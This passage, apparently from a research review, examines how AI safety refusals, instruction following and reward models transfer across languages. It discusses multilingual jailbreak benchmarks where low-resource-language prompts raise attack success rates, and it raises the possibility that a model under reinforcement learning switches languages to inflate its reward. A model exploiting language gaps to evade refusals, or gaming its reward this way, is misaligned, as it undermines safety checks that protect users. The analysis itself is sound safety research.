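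P(safe) = σ( α_i · [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first bracket is the model's ability to stay safe and the second is the difficulty of the prompt. English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all 0 there.

| Term | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| θ_j | General safety of the model | 0.92 on average, −0.36 for Grok models without reasoning |
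| δ_jL | Change in that model's safety in language L | About −0.26 on average outside English |
| β_i | Difficulty of the prompt in English | Nearly the same in separate halves of the data (correlation 0.985) |
| γ_L | Difficulty that language L adds to every prompt | Up to about 0.7 in size |
| τ_iL | Difficulty that language L adds to this prompt in particular | Median size 0.46, largest value 8.56 |
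| α_i | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2.72 on average |

Suppose a model answers a prompt safely 95% of the time in English, and the prompt has an average α of 2.72. If the prompt has a typical τ of 0.46 in another language and nothing else changes, the probability of a safe answer falls to about 84%, so the ASR rises from 5% to about 16%. A negative τ makes a safe answer more likely, and about 41% of the real τ estimates were negative.

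Zhang and colleagues tested 16 closed models at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages, which produced 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, judged them. Answers to the same prompt varied more in low-resource languages, so tests that collect only one answer per prompt are less reliable there.

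The estimates of τ suggest that the weaknesses are often specific to certain prompts. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts had a positive τ larger than the language-wide effect, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest values were concentrated in prompts about physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offenses, while prompts about discrimination had lower values.

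The language-wide terms are harder to interpret, because adding the same amount to γ for Swahili and to every model's δ for Swahili would leave all the predictions unchanged. Whether Swahili prompts are harder or all the models are weaker in Swahili therefore can't be determined from the data alone, so the split between the two terms depends on statistical assumptions.

Separating γ from τ also requires assuming that some prompts are equally difficult in every language once the language-wide effect is removed. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that came closest to this. They tested their selection method on simulated data resembling the real results. When half of the simulated prompts behaved differently across languages, 27% of the prompts the method chose were from that half.

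### Models that are less safe in English

The most surprising result, that English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations, doesn't depend on these assumptions because it also appears in the raw rates. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. Since several configurations can belong to one model, a better count is six of the 16 models. The GPT models more often followed the older pattern and were least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

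Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. The Bengali rate may be lower because Grok didn't understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by having another model look for replies that showed the language hadn't been understood. It found them in 2.2% of cases across three low-resource languages, and excluding them changed the attack success rates by less than one percentage point. The check could miss cases where a model misunderstood a request but still produced a fluent answer or refusal.

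The reversal also appeared on XSafety in 22 of 53 configurations, but not the same ones, with eight more from GPT and eight fewer from Grok. Marx and Dunaiski found the opposite in their single-request test, where English was the safest language even for DeepSeek and Grok, but they used different model versions and only 47 prompts. Which language appears least safe can therefore depend on the prompts and the model version.

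### Errors in prompts, answers and judges

Zhang and colleagues also used τ to find mistranslations in MultiJail. They looked for prompts with an unusually high τ and a poor rating from native speakers, and found six severe mistranslations in Bengali and Chinese. In Bengali, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" and "drugs" had become "medicine". In Chinese, drugging someone's drink had become secretly drinking it. A model's answer to a mistranslated prompt may be harmless, but the test can still count it as a failure to refuse to help with a crime. The hot-wiring prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest values of τ.

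Such errors are fairly common for a dataset whose creators aimed for a pass rate above 97%. Native speakers rated 945 of its translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 11%. Bad translations produced some of the extreme cases, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so it is unlikely to explain the general pattern. Cultural differences may also contribute. Among 30 perfectly translated prompts with an extreme τ, native speakers thought that 12 contained a concept foreign to their culture or came across differently there.

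Some of the English originals are also questionable. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as mostly harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing to answer it lowers a model's ASR without making the model safer.

Mistranslation can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. A prompt that loses its harmful meaning in translation may get a helpful answer that the judge marks as unsafe, while a garbled prompt may get a useless answer that counts as safe. Filtering out bad translations reduces both problems but leaves fewer prompts to test.

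Judges can also introduce errors. In a check of 30 answers per language, the average kappa between the judge, GPT-5.2, and two human raters was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 0.73 in Bengali. But it was 1.0 in Swahili, so agreement wasn't consistently lower in low-resource languages. The samples were small, and the raters used Google Translate for most of the languages, including Swahili.

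The choice of judge model can affect the measured attack success rate as much as the choice of language. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the measured rate for one GPT-4o-mini configuration rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. Three judge models also agreed less in Javanese than in any other language. In some commercial models, the remaining gap between languages is only a few points and could come partly from the judge.

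Deng and colleagues and Wang and colleagues translated answers into English before judging them. This avoids relying on the judge's knowledge of other languages but adds another chance for meaning to change. Atil and colleagues judged the original answers because this was more accurate in their preliminary tests. They also had native speakers label 100 answers in each language except Swahili.

### What a gap can reveal about the learned rule

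A model may be less safe in some languages because its refusals are tied to English or because it misreads the requests. In 2023, Wang and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to think in English and then reply in the original language, and its unsafe answers to non-English prompts fell by 42%. This makes misreading less likely to be the whole explanation. It suggests that the model could already interpret many of the requests it had been answering, and refused them more readily when it worked through English. The added instruction might also have made it more cautious in general.

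The absence of a gap between languages is as hard to interpret as a gap. GPT-4o refuses Bengali requests that GPT-4 answered. This could be because a rule learned in English now transfers better, or because OpenAI added Bengali examples to the safety training. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the languages in that training. It also hasn't disclosed the size of either model, so the improvement isn't evidence about scale.

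Refusals have much in common across languages. Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to nine languages and used it to predict which answers would be safe in the tenth. Its average score was 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based only on each model's overall refusal rate scored 0.70. Prompts that get past a model's refusals in some languages therefore tend to do so in others. This would be expected if refusal depended on the meaning of a request, but training separate rules on translations of the same examples could produce the same pattern.

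The reversal in Grok and DeepSeek shows that safety gaps between languages can have causes other than refusals failing to transfer, since models that learned to refuse mainly in English should be safest in English. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the mechanism, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently. Helpfulness could also transfer incompletely. A model that learned to follow instructions mostly from English examples might comply more readily in English than in Bengali, whether or not the request is harmful.

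## Instruction following and reasoning trained mainly in English

In experiments on instruction following, researchers do the fine-tuning themselves and choose its languages, so they can measure how much English training alone carries over to other languages, which tests of released models can't do. Some of these experiments also cover a wide range of model sizes.

### The InstructGPT observation

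In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, which rarely followed instructions without careful prompting. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although its fine-tuning data contained very few of them. An automatic classifier labeled about 96% of the 110,000 examples as English, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues estimate that the true share may be 99% or more.

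Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how well InstructGPT follows instructions in other languages. Human raters compared models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, but the prompts were mostly English. The paper's only example in another language is a French prompt that asks the largest model for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues picked this prompt to illustrate the behavior. The prompt also ends by asking for a reply in French, so it doesn't test whether the model chooses the user's language without being told. They add that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in another language.

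The observation also does not clearly show transfer from English. Even if only 1% of the 110,000 examples were in other languages, that would be 1,100 examples, and the classifier found more than 20 such languages, including French.

### How a few examples in other languages change the result

Such a small share can have a large effect. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. They used 4,640 English instructions with answers, which they translated into 11 other languages with Google Translate so every version had the same content. A larger PaLM 2 model compared the answers of each model being tested with those of a model tuned entirely in the target language. A score of 50% means the two were equally good, and 0% means the model being tested lost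 every comparison.

Training in any single language carried over to the others to some degree. English was the best source on average. Hindi was the weakest, but the model tuned on it still scored over 30% in nine of the 11 other languages. When Shaham and colleagues replaced just 40 English examples with examples in the other languages, scores in those languages rose substantially. When they repeated the experiment with only five languages besides English, replacing 1% of the examples also improved scores in six languages that were not in the fine-tuning data.

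The forty examples probably work by resolving an ambiguity. They are too few to teach a model Estonian, so it must have learned the language in pretraining. English data fit both "follow instructions" and "follow instructions in English", and a few counterexamples rule out the second. Langosco and colleagues saw a similar effect when they moved the coin in 2% of their game levels. InstructGPT's data may have contained about the same share of other languages, so those examples could have contributed as much to its French story as the English ones did.

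### Doing the task and answering in the right language

A model may do a task correctly when prompted in a new language but reply in English, or it may reply in fluent Russian with wrong information. Many tests measure only whether the model does the task correctly or only whether it replies fluently in the right language.

*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes fine-tuning two families of multilingual models, BLOOM and mT5, on a large collection of language tasks to produce BLOOMZ and mT0. One version used only English data and another used data in 46 languages. The researchers then tested the models on new kinds of task, such as choosing the likelier ending of a story. English-only fine-tuning raised the multilingual sentence-completion score of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM by more than 50%. But these tests didn't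 require the model to write anything, because the researchers only checked which of the given options it assigned the highest probability. The instructions were also in English, even when the text was not.

How much a model's performance depends on the language of its instructions varies by task. BLOOMZ was trained on data in many languages but with English instructions. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it scored 53% with English instructions and 40% with human translations of them, where guessing would give 33%. Adding machine-translated instructions to the training data raised the score with human-translated instructions to 44% but lowered the score with English ones to 49%. On the other three tasks, using machine-translated instructions lowered BLOOMZ's scores by at most 2.5 percentage points.

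In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-2 on 15,000 English instructions and tested its written answers in English, French, Portuguese and Russian. Native or fluent speakers rated answers to 30 instructions, scoring each quality separately from 0 to 2. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model.

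| Quality | English | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Right language | 2.00 | 1.87 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 |
| Overall helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 1.98 |

The form of a good answer carried over to other languages better than its content. When explaining the rules of games popular in the United States, the model did well in English but often made up the rules in other languages. It also made more calculation errors in those languages. Adding translated examples to the training data improved the model's score for using the right language but not for factual accuracy. The model therefore probably gets facts wrong in Russian because it fails to retrieve knowledge, rather than because it fails to follow Russian instructions.

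Training choices that hardly matter in English can determine how well the behavior transfers, so a developer who checks only English results could easily choose settings that transfer poorly. When Chirkova and Nikoulina replaced the 15,000 instructions with 1,000 carefully selected ones, helpfulness fell from 1.77 to 1.60 in English, but from 1.35 to 0.94 in the other languages. The score for using the right language dropped from 1.87 to 1.27. A learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times the best value also made models answer in the wrong language or mix languages.

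Shaham and colleagues found by inspection that their models consistently answered in the language of the instruction, even after training in a single language. They suggest that PaLM 2's more multilingual pretraining explains this. Philippy and colleagues, whose models learned only from examples in the prompt, found no consistent relation between succeeding at a task and answering in the right language, so developers need to test the two separately.

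### Foreign text in "English" pretraining data

LLaMA-2 gave answers in French and Russian although its training data were mostly English. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute its abilities outside English to the text in other languages that large collections of web text always contain, so these answers may not show transfer to languages barely seen in training.

Sutawika and colleagues measured such contamination in BLOOM's pretraining corpus, which was supposed to contain 46 human languages. They ran a language detector on every sentence in a 1% sample of the corpus (51 million documents). The detector found Japanese in 0.54% of the text, Russian in 0.03% and Thai in 0.006%, although none of these was among the 46. Almost half of the Japanese was in documents labeled as English. Even 0.006% implies that BLOOM was trained on about 20 million Thai tokens (words or pieces of words).

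The next table compares the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ with the 13-billion-parameter mT0, both after multilingual fine-tuning and with English instructions. The "new" languages were absent from both models' fine-tuning data. BLOOM's pretraining data included them only by accident, while mT5's pretraining covered them.

| Task (score from guessing) | BLOOMZ, fine-tuned languages | BLOOMZ, new languages | mT0, fine-tuned languages | mT0, new languages |
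|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences (33%) | 53.0% | 45.7% | 48.2% | 48.5% |
| Cause and effect (50%) | 72.5% | 54.3% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| Story endings (50%) | 81.7% | 61.6% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Resolving pronouns (50%) | 60.1% | 56.0% | 70.5% | 70.8% |

BLOOMZ did better than guessing in the new languages, but it lost much of its advantage on three of the tasks. The much smaller mT0 lost little except on the cause-and-effect task. The models also differ in design and amount of pretraining, which could explain some of the gap, but the comparison suggests that pretraining on a language matters more than parameter count.

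These results are still valid despite contamination, since cross-lingual transfer concerns the languages in the fine-tuning data. But they show a model extending a behavior to a language it already partly knows. Contamination also makes the effect of scale harder to interpret. If a larger model learns more from the same few million tokens of Thai, it will behave better in Thai than a smaller model even if its fine-tuning generalizes no better.

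### Reasoning

English training can also improve exam results in other languages. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 models of about 7 billion parameters on ten English datasets, including mathematics and programming. Some had been built for English and others for Chinese or Japanese. Gains on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, correlated strongly with gains on its Japanese and Chinese counterparts.

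A correlation shows that the datasets that help most in English also tend to help most in Japanese, but it doesn't measure how much of the gain carries over. If every Japanese gain were a tenth of the English one, the correlation would still be perfect. The exams test knowledge as well as reasoning, and a correct choice doesn't show which language the model used to work out the answer.

Harada and colleagues also found that performance gains correlated most strongly with parameter changes in the middle layers, even though the later layers changed more. In at least one model, LLaMA3-8B, activations for different languages converge in the middle layers, so changes there could plausibly affect several languages at once. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

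English may be a less useful source when models learn from examples in the prompt. Philippy and colleagues tested this on seven tasks, including mathematical word problems, and English was the worst source language in about 16% of cases. They also report that languages in which models perform well tend to be poor sources, with a correlation of −0.93. Their scoring alone could produce this correlation, because a language's score as a source is its average effect on all the other languages. The average for English therefore leaves out English, the easiest target. If the source language made no difference, the correlation would be exactly −1.

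Reinforcement learning on mathematics often rewards a model only for the final number, which is the same in every language. If the model reasons more accurately in English, this reward could favor working in English even when the question is in Swahili. The model's accuracy on Swahili questions would then rise while its language consistency fell. A fair test of reasoning would therefore have to record the final answer, the language of the working and the language of the reply.

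### Model size and the number of training languages

Sutawika and colleagues compared the widest range of sizes, using BLOOM models with 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Fine-tuning helped even the smallest model, and the gap between tuned and untuned models grew considerably with size. Larger models did better in every language tested.

This is good evidence that larger models gain more from fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that they transfer more across languages. The researchers released English-only versions of BLOOMZ at just two sizes, 7.1 and 176 billion parameters, so only the multilingual versions cover the full range of sizes. The amount of fine-tuning also varied, from 0.5 billion tokens for one model to 8.4 billion for two others, because the researchers used validation results to decide when to stop each run. Finally, the gains in Swahili and English could grow in proportion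 as models get larger, in which case the fraction of the benefit that reaches Swahili would stay the same.

Chirkova and Nikoulina provide a smaller comparison with English-only training. Between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, average helpfulness in other languages rose from 1.19 to 1.35, while in English it fell slightly, from 1.87 to 1.77. The average for other languages thus rose from 64% to 76% of the English score. When GPT-3.5 rated responses to 113 instructions, this percentage rose from 84% to 91%. These percentages are not transfer ratios, because Chirkova and Nikoulina don't report scores for the untuned models. Much of the improvement may come from answering in the right language more often, since factual accuracy barely changed (1.42 to 1.46).

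Two sizes are too few to fit a curve, and Sutawika and colleagues plot accuracy against size without deriving a formula. The number of fine-tuning languages has a clearer effect. Shaham and colleagues divided a fixed number of examples among one to six languages and tested the model in six others. The average score rose with each added language up to four, where it came close to 50%, and then leveled off. With four languages, the model did nearly as well in a language it had not been tuned on as a model tuned entirely in that language. They used only one size of PaLM 2, so they could not test whether larger models need fewer languages.

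In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) report that, for the same amount of computation, tuning one model on several languages worked as well as or better than tuning a separate model for each.

### Why refusals may behave differently

Models score well on tests of instruction following by answering, so a model that had learned to answer every request would pass them in every language. The near-perfect harmlessness scores in French, Portuguese and Russian are not evidence against this possibility, because the instructions were ordinary requests such as writing an email or giving advice. To refuse, a model must recognize an exception and withhold an answer it could otherwise give.

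The two behaviors can also transfer to different degrees. If English fine-tuning improves a model's answers in Zulu more than its refusals, the attack success rate in Zulu can rise even though both behaviors have transferred. The rise between the small and medium models in the earlier hypothetical example was similar.

Partial transfer is also less acceptable for refusals than for helpfulness. An assistant that is 76% as helpful in Russian as in English is still useful, but one that refused 99% of harmful requests in English and 76% as many in Russian would fail to refuse about a quarter of the Russian ones.

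Adding a few dozen helpful examples in other languages to improve instruction following, while every refusal stays in English, could teach a model to use English as a cue for refusing. A stronger version of this mixture had that effect in the toy model. Adding refusals in the other languages would remove the cue.

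## Reward models used in languages they were not trained on

Adding refusals in other languages requires judgments of answers in those languages. A developer could avoid collecting them if a reward model trained on English judgments also scored Spanish or Turkish answers sensibly. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reuse Your Rewards* by using a reward model trained in one language (the source) to steer a model that writes in another (the target).

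### How a reward model steers a writer

Write r for the score that a reward model gives an answer. When the training data consist of pairs of answers with one marked as better, developers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize

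loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

This loss is 0.13 when the better answer scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged.

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-n selection. The writer produces n answers to a prompt (64 in this study) and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The writer's parameters stay the same. Reinforcement learning does change them, in order to maximize the average of

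r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting copy assigns to it. The term in brackets penalizes drift from the starting copy, and β (0.1 in this study) sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model could drift into odd text that happens to score well.

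### The experiment and its results

Wu and colleagues tested summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese with mT5-XL, which has 3.7 billion parameters. People had rated summaries individually as good or bad, so the reward models for this task were binary classifiers. For open-ended dialog in English, Spanish and Russian, they used PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and trained the reward models on pairs of responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the main experiments, they had already fine-tuned each text-generating model on examples in the target language, so only the reward model's training data came from another language.

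Evaluators compared each steered model's output with the same model's output before steering. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the steered version wins, so 50% means no improvement. The evaluators were the target-language reward model, two large language models (GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L) and people, who judged only English and Spanish text. GPT-4 and PaLM-2-L agreed with people 59% to 69% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another in comparable work.

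The table gives PaLM-2-L's win rates for summaries chosen by best-of-n selection.

| Reward model's language | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 50.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 63.0% | 60.4% |
| English | 56.4% | 55.5% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 67.2% | 63.1% |
| Spanish | 51.9% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 57.5% |
| Russian | 48.1% | 46.5% | 59.2% | 63.6% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
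| Turkish | 53.3% | 52.9% | 62.6% | 66.6% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| Vietnamese | 46.5% | 48.2% | 60.0% | 65.6% | 62.1% | 58.0% |

A reward model trained in another language improved the summaries in 26 of the 30 language pairings. The four exceptions were the Russian and Vietnamese reward models applied to German and English summaries.

People preferred the steered version more than half the time in all 22 cross-lingual pairings they judged, although three of these results were only about 52%. The paper's headline figure of over 70% comes from one pairing, in which people preferred English dialog steered by a Spanish reward model in 71.4% of about 100 comparisons. The margin of error for that result is roughly nine points. When an English reward model steered Spanish dialog, the rate was 52.0%.

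Direct transfer also did slightly better than translating the judgments into the target language and training a new reward model on them, with average win rates of 58.8% versus 57.5%. Translation errors could explain a difference this small. Its practical advantage is clearer, since one reward model can serve every target language.

### Does a mismatch of language help?

In some pairings, a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the language of the summaries. For Russian summaries, the win rate was 70.7% with an English reward model and 63.6% with a Russian one. Wu and colleagues suggest that the mismatch prevents the summarizing model from exploiting some of the reward model's biases. A Russian reward model may have learned to favor particular Russian words, and the summarizing model can raise its score by using them. An English reward model has biases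 too, but they mostly concern English words, which a model writing in Russian rarely produces.

Foreign reward models do about as well as native ones on average, whereas they should do better if this were a general effect. In the table, foreign reward models average 58.8% and native ones 58.7%. Each language appears equally often as source and target in both averages, so differences in data quality between languages don't distort the comparison. When GPT-4 judges the same method, the averages are 58.4% for foreign and 58.6% for native reward models. With reinforcement learning, which gives the writing model more opportunity to exploit a reward model's quirks because it trains directly on the scores, GPT-4's averages are 58.4% and 59.0%. Mismatch could still have a benefit if it happened to be cancelled out because reward models judge foreign text less accurately.

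English was the best source for every target language in the table. This may simply be because its reward model learned from 14,031 rated summaries, compared with 7,679 to 8,741 for the others. But the amount of data can't explain everything, because with reinforcement learning, GPT-4 rated Vietnamese as the best source for five of the six target languages. The Vietnamese reward model had only 7,844 examples and, in its own language, was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common rating.

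The researchers offer three pieces of evidence for their explanation, all weak. First, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from the words in a summary, ignoring word order. This worked better when the reward model scored its own language (R² of 0.65, where 1 is perfect prediction) than when it scored a foreign one (0.63). The difference is tiny, and scores would also be harder to predict if the reward model processed the foreign language less reliably. A good fit also doesn't show that the words that predict the scores are quirks, since a good summary of an article about a flood will usually contain the word "flood".

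They also note that foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the native reward model is the evaluator. This would happen even if their explanation were wrong, because the native reward model is then grading answers selected or trained to score well with it. The advantage over translated judgments fits their explanation, but they acknowledge that translation quality confounds it. They also found no clear relation between a writer's win rate and its distance from the starting copy, and they report no sign of the over-optimization that they say the mismatch prevents.

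### What the reward model may have learned

Part of what transfers between languages may be a reliance on answer length, which works as a cue in any language, so successful transfer doesn't show that a reward model responds to meaning. The English dialog reward model picked the answer that people preferred in 68.4% of Spanish pairs. A rule that always picked the longer answer or always the shorter one, depending on which worked in training, reached 68.1%. Overall, the dialog reward models agreed with this rule on 72.6% of pairs, compared with the 56.6% that their accuracy alone would predict. They were not following length alone, however.

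The summarization reward models were useful for steering even though they were often only a few points more accurate than always giving the more common rating. Their accuracy in a target language was almost no help in predicting which source language would work best for steering there. Selecting from 64 candidates can improve the average summary even if the reward model makes many mistakes.

### The same judgments in five languages

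In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 86,000 English preference pairs and on machine translations of the same pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, so unequal amounts of data don't affect the comparison. They then measured how often each model chose the better of two answers in a translated version of RewardBench, a standard English test.

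With 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, the English reward model beat the native one in all four languages, by 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. This suggests that English originals are better training data than translations. It doesn't show that English is a better language for judgments, and a native reward model trained on native speakers' judgments might do better than either of these models.

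The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model chose the better chat answer 54.7% of the time, close to guessing, while the native model reached 68.7%. On reasoning, the English-trained model scored 79.3% and the native model 52.6%. Much of the reasoning category is programming, and code looks much the same whatever the language of the surrounding text.

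Safety judgments transferred well. The English-trained Llama model scored 90.2% on the safety category in English and averaged 86.2% in the other four languages. The English-trained Qwen model scored 87.3% and 86.6%. A reward model can therefore learn from English data to prefer the safer of two answers, at least in these languages, so the evidence for transfer covers safety as well as summary quality.

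Hong and colleagues argue that English training works because it disturbs the original model least. They passed translations of the same text through each reward model and measured how similar the activations were. Korean training made the activations most similar across languages, while English training changed them least. This complicates the idea that more similar representations produce more transfer. But activations can also become similar because a model has lost information, and the measurement doesn't show whether texts with different meanings still produce different activations.

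### Results at more than one size

Wu and colleagues used one model size per task. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 reward models of two sizes on the same data, so their results are more useful for comparing model sizes. The averages below are calculated from their scores.

| Reward model and test | All tasks, 3B | All tasks, 7B | Safety, 3B | Safety, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested in English | 86.8% | 89.9% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
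| Trained in English, tested in the other four languages | 75.5% | 76.0% | 86.6% | 88.7% |
| Trained and tested in the same non-English language | 72.3% | 75.6% | 83.3% | 86.9% |

The larger English reward model scored 3.1 points higher than the smaller one in English but only 0.5 higher in other languages, so the gap between English and the other languages widened. On safety, it gained 3.0 points in English and about 2 in other languages. Native reward models improved more, and the English model's lead over them fell from 3.2 points to 0.4. At 7 billion parameters, the Spanish-trained model beat the English-trained one in Spanish, Italian and Chinese. These results don't support the prediction that transfer becomes more complete with size, but they are weak evidence against it because the two sizes are close together and the paper gives only one score for each reward model.

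*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of model sizes on RewardBench examples translated into 23 languages with Google Translate, after removing bad translations. Larger models of the same family scored higher on average. Meta's Llama 3.1 went from 63.8% with 8 billion parameters to 75.5% with 70 billion, and Cohere's Aya Expanse went from 65.2% with 8 billion to 71.9% with 32 billion. These models acted as judges by following a written prompt, without separate reward training, and their developers had trained them in several languages. The higher scores could therefore reflect better judgment in every language, including English, rather than better transfer between languages.

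The variance of the scores across languages is more informative, and it shows no consistent trend. It fell from 3.8 to 1.4 in Llama 3.1, stayed at 1.5 in Llama 3, and rose from 1.4 to 3.4 in Aya Expanse.

The kind of reward model made a clearer difference. Prompted language models did about 3% worse on average than in English, while reward models that output a score and models trained with DPO did more than 8% worse. Among the ten best models, the change in safety accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.9 points to a loss of 11.7. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the prompted judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, outperform the benchmark's original baselines.

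### Low-resource languages

Most results so far are for languages with plenty of text. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of images and text, notes that none of the languages in M-RewardBench counts as low-resource and adds Kazakh for that reason. According to *mR3* (2025), the MM-Eval benchmark covers 18 languages in its main tests and 122 in an additional set.

A reward model's preference for safe answers can fail to transfer to a low-resource language. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter safety reward model on a safe and an unsafe answer to the question "Can you teach me to hotwire cars?" The model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi. In Bodo, a language of northeastern India, it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one. Across many such questions, the scores for safe and unsafe answers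 were clearly separate in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo.

The reward model may have been unable to read Bodo. However, Ghosal and colleagues raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy in Bodo by 12.81% by adding well-chosen examples to the prompt, mostly from related languages such as Hindi. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable if a better prompt quickly brings out good performance, and by that test the model already had some of the necessary ability. The method needed labeled examples in Bodo, though, to learn which examples to put in the prompt.

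Training on English preferences doesn't always help much, even in larger languages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compares English-trained reward models with an untrained base model on translated forum posts. Accuracy rose from 51% to 68% for simple explanations in Chinese but stayed at 57% for science questions in Korean. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) is more encouraging. It uses what a model has learned from English preferences as the reward for its answers in other languages, and reports improvement in Bengali, Swahili and Thai.

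### Scores that shift with the language

A reward model can rank answers correctly in every language and still be unsafe to use as a filter. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, 2026) gave eight judges the same content in 23 languages and found that scores were higher in languages with less text on the web. For the four trained reward models, the rank correlation between score and amount of web text was −0.81.

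One reward model, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, ranked the answers correctly in 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. When the researchers applied the same cutoff score to all languages, 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed. One answer that accepted the premise of a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. The model ranked it below the better answer in both languages, but only the English version fell below the cutoff.

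The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so if both answers in every training pair are in the same language, adding a constant to all Ukrainian scores doesn't change the loss. The constant also cancels in best-of-n selection when all the candidates are in Ukrainian, so it wouldn't affect the results in *Reuse Your Rewards*. It does matter for a safety filter with a fixed cutoff, and it could matter in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained might raise its reward by switching languages. Zhou and colleagues didn't train a model to test whether this happens.

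The cause is uncertain. The reward models gave higher scores to text that was less predictable to them, but language still affected scores after the researchers accounted for this. The researchers describe the translations in M-RewardBench as entirely human, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they used Google Translate, so the content may have differed slightly between languages. Still, one would expect bad translations to lower scores. The bias also appeared in two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, whose acceptance rates differed between languages by 14 to 33 points.

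The bias can instead favor English answers when the grading criteria are in English. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that, in exploratory checks on a medical benchmark, English answers to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish answers. Translating the criteria into Spanish raised the Spanish answers' scores. A model trained on the English criteria could therefore learn to answer Spanish speakers in English.

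### A transferable judge is not a transferable goal

These experiments show that a reward model's judgments can carry over to another language, but not that a model steered by those judgments has a goal that holds across languages. Best-of-n selection can't show this because it leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. Wu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but they both rewarded and tested the model in Spanish, so the result would be the same whether it had learned to "write good summaries" or to "write good summaries in Spanish".

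Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately in each target language, so the model was again tested in the language it was trained in. Choosing the pairs with an English reward model raised its win rate by up to 9.3 points. A developer could use one English reward model to teach a model refusals in 20 languages, and the model could learn either one general refusal rule or 20 separate ones.

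Judging summaries well also doesn't show that a reward model is reliable enough for refusals, where partial transfer is less acceptable. The safety results on RewardBench are more relevant to a safety filter, but they only measure whether the model prefers the better of two answers. If both answers are harmful, a filter has to reject both.

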